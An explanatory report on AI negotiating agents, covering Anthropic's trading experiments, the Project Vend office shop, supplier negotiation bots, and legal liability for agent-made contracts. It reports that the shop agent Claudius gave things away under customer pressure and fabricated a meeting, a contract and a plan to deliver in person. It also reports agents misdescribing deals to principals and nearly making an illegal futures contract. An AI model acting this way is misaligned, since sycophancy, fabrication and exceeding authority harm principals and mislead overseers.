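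Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals. Better haggling cannot fix this, because an agent that ranks its principal's preferences wrongly may negotiate hard for a book the principal will never read.

After the original trades, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Realtid reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by six times as much.

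The small advantage of ruthlessness appeared in a market where half the agents were cooperative, so we can't infer from it how everyone would fare if all the agents were ruthless. They might get stuck with their original books, or they might trade much as before, since a tough negotiator has less to demand in a swap than in a sale with an adjustable price.

### Why instructions mattered so little

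Telling an agent to be tough also made no clear difference in Project Deal. About 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and as buyers they paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778). Their items sold for about $6 more each, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not significant. In the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues, by contrast, the text of the instructions predicted 63% of the variation in results. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two findings.

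The findings conflict partly because they count different things as "instructions". The asking price that a seller gave in the interview was also an instruction, probably the most important one. Anthropic removed the effect of that price, so it tested whether a tough manner helps an agent that already has its price. The car-sale figure includes the effect of everything in the text, including targets, limits, planned concessions and tone. Instructions that demand more may well earn more, but Project Deal cannot show whether they do, because the people who asked for higher prices may have owned better things.

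The instructions also differed much less. Participants in the car sale wrote their own playbooks, while Claude's interviews in Project Deal probably evened out differences in skill. Project Swap narrowed the range further, to two approaches that Anthropic had chosen. Experiments that limit the instructions in this way can't measure how much a terrible playbook worsens the outcome.

All the agents in the car sale ran on one model, while Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest. If Anthropic had compared two models of nearly equal ability, the choice of model might have looked unimportant and the instructions relatively powerful. Whether one factor appears to matter more than another depends on how much the researchers varied each one.

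Project Deal was much better at detecting an effect of the model than an effect of aggressive instructions. Anthropic could compare the same person and the same item with Opus and with Haiku, but each participant's attitude to bargaining stayed the same in all four markets, so judging aggressive instructions meant comparing different people. The result for buyers is compatible with aggressive instructions saving them as much as about $3.30 per item or costing them as much as about $4.50 extra. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so the experiment does not show that tough instructions help buyers less than a better model does.

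Project Swap is the stronger evidence on this point because Anthropic assigned the instructions itself and repeated the trades many times, which removes differences between people and much of the chance variation. The instructions still had only a small effect. The international competition offers some support too, because an agent's dominance affected results less consistently there than its warmth did. It is plausible that a general order to be tough achieves little and that principals gain more from giving specific prices, limits and plans.

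### A shopkeeper that gave things away

Agents in those two markets dealt only with each other, but in Project Vend an agent sold to human customers. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was meant to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

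Customers talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes and got it to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. It also offered staff a 25% discount. When an employee pointed out that staff made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but brought them back within days. It lost money overall, most of all on metal cubes it sold below cost.

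Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. Running a shop makes this fault more likely to appear, because the model hears from customers but not from the principal, who bears the loss. Human shopkeepers also give discounts, but few would keep giving them to nearly every customer while losing money, so the model's behavior looks more like excessive agreeableness than imitation of an average person.

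Some of Claudius's mistakes look like failures of commercial judgement rather than agreeableness. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost about $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An agent eager to please would have ordered the drinks. Claudius also did not respond when someone pointed out that it was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It raised a price because of high demand only once.

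On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent messages to the company's security staff. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April Fools' Day and inventing a meeting in which security had explained the episode as a joke.

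Anthropic does not know what caused this. The fictional address suggests that the model had started telling a story, which could happen after a long conversation in which it played a businessperson. The model went further than the agent with the new chair, because customers could have relied on its promise of a delivery.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and that weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. But so much changed at once, including the employees growing tired of pressing for bargains, that nobody can say how much the newer models contributed.

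Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Some of the generosity had shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits, as one would expect if the instructions had blocked discounts without changing the underlying tendency. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it was a poor check on that tendency. Anthropic compares the resulting decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

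Anthropic then gave the set-ups from both phases to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had no stake in the shop's survival. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that the newsroom agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. The journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including the console and the fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

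The reporters were trying to break the system, so the episode does not show how an agent would do with ordinary customers. But a shop open to the public also gets people who try to break it, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. All of the models in the shop date from 2025, and later ones may be harder to persuade.

### Negotiating with suppliers

Large companies have a reason to automate negotiation, because they have far more suppliers than their buyers have time to haggle with. Walmart tried this in Canada in 2021 with a chatbot from Pactum. In a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, Remko Van Hoek and three co-authors, some of them Walmart managers, reported that the chatbot reached a deal with 64% of the suppliers in the trial and saved an average of 1.5%.

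A saving of 1.5% is worth having on contracts that nobody would otherwise have renegotiated, but it does not show that the software bargains better than a person. Testing that would require human buyers to negotiate with a comparable group of suppliers. The figures also come partly from the customer that chose the system. The trial is weak evidence about the habits that large language models learn from human text, because it took place before companies commonly built negotiating agents on such models.

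*Brave new procurement deals* provides more independent evidence. In its experiments, agents with competitive instructions did get larger discounts from human suppliers. This is another reason not to generalise from Project Deal's finding about aggressive instructions. A person may give in to a tough agent or take offence, while another Claude agent would do neither.

Even a slight bargaining habit is expensive when an agent negotiates a company's purchases. If the agent concedes 1% too much in every negotiation, the company loses $100,000 on $10 million of purchases, and its suppliers may learn to expect the concession.

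### Who is bound by an agent's promise?

Suppose the car owner's agent is told not to sell for less than $18,000 but accepts $17,500. If a human representative had done this, the owner might still have to honour the sale, provided the owner's conduct had given the buyer good reason to think the representative could set the price. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The owner could also be bound by ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised deal afterwards, for instance by keeping the money.

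Whether the same rules cover software is less certain. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* presents the views of Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman. They argue that existing rules on representatives, including ratification, could bind companies to contracts that their AI agents negotiate. But contract law rests on ideas such as consent, notice and intent, which are hard to apply when no person on either side has read the terms. They also expect disputes over what an agent agreed to, so companies will need reliable records. One faulty agent could repeat an error in thousands of contracts and provoke a class action. Some newer forms of payment also cannot be reversed.

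Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part I* distinguishes agents that need explicit confirmation from those that act alone once set up, and considers the difference very important for authority and liability. A person who has clicked to approve a deal will find it harder to disown. That is a problem if the agent misdescribed the deal, as agents sometimes did when asking for approval in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

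In Project Vend, two agents nearly made a contract that no court should enforce. An engineer asked to agree on a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, and the two sides would settle any difference from the January price in cash. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures. Neither the spending limit nor the profit target would have stopped the deal.

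Law firms expect companies to have disputes with their software providers as well as their counterparties. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a customer-service agent may offer concessions beyond its authority. In another example, an agent is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each but buys one chair a thousand times. The bill is $100,000 instead of $1,000, and the user may allege gross negligence to avoid a cap on damages in the provider's contract.

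Providers are trying to avoid paying for their AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for them. The article also discusses the AI Agent Accountability Act, which two American senators announced in October 2026. The act would expose both the builders and the business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking, but it would not decide who pays for a bad bargain.

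A contract can settle some of this in advance. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a schedule that lists what an agent may do, which systems it may use and when a person must approve its next step. For the car sale, the schedule could require approval for any price below $19,000. The schedule divides responsibility between the provider and its customer, but a buyer who has never seen it may still argue that the agent appeared to have full authority.

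In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers negotiate for a client while respecting a fair outcome, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*. Anthropic declined to comment. The uses under discussion for negotiating agents include haggling over purchases, resolving customer service complaints and asking for a higher salary. One idea, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney, is a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. A counterparty could then check an agent's authority before relying on its promises, though the document would have to leave out the reservation price.

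The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its principal and how much it should distrust other agents. Frequent questions defeat the purpose of delegating, and an agent that suspects everyone will refuse good offers as well as fraudulent ones.

Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare the agents to human intermediaries. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Agents might need similar certification, plus a test of whether they understand the person they represent. But a duty to get the best price would be hard to reconcile with respect for a fair outcome, at least when price is the only issue.
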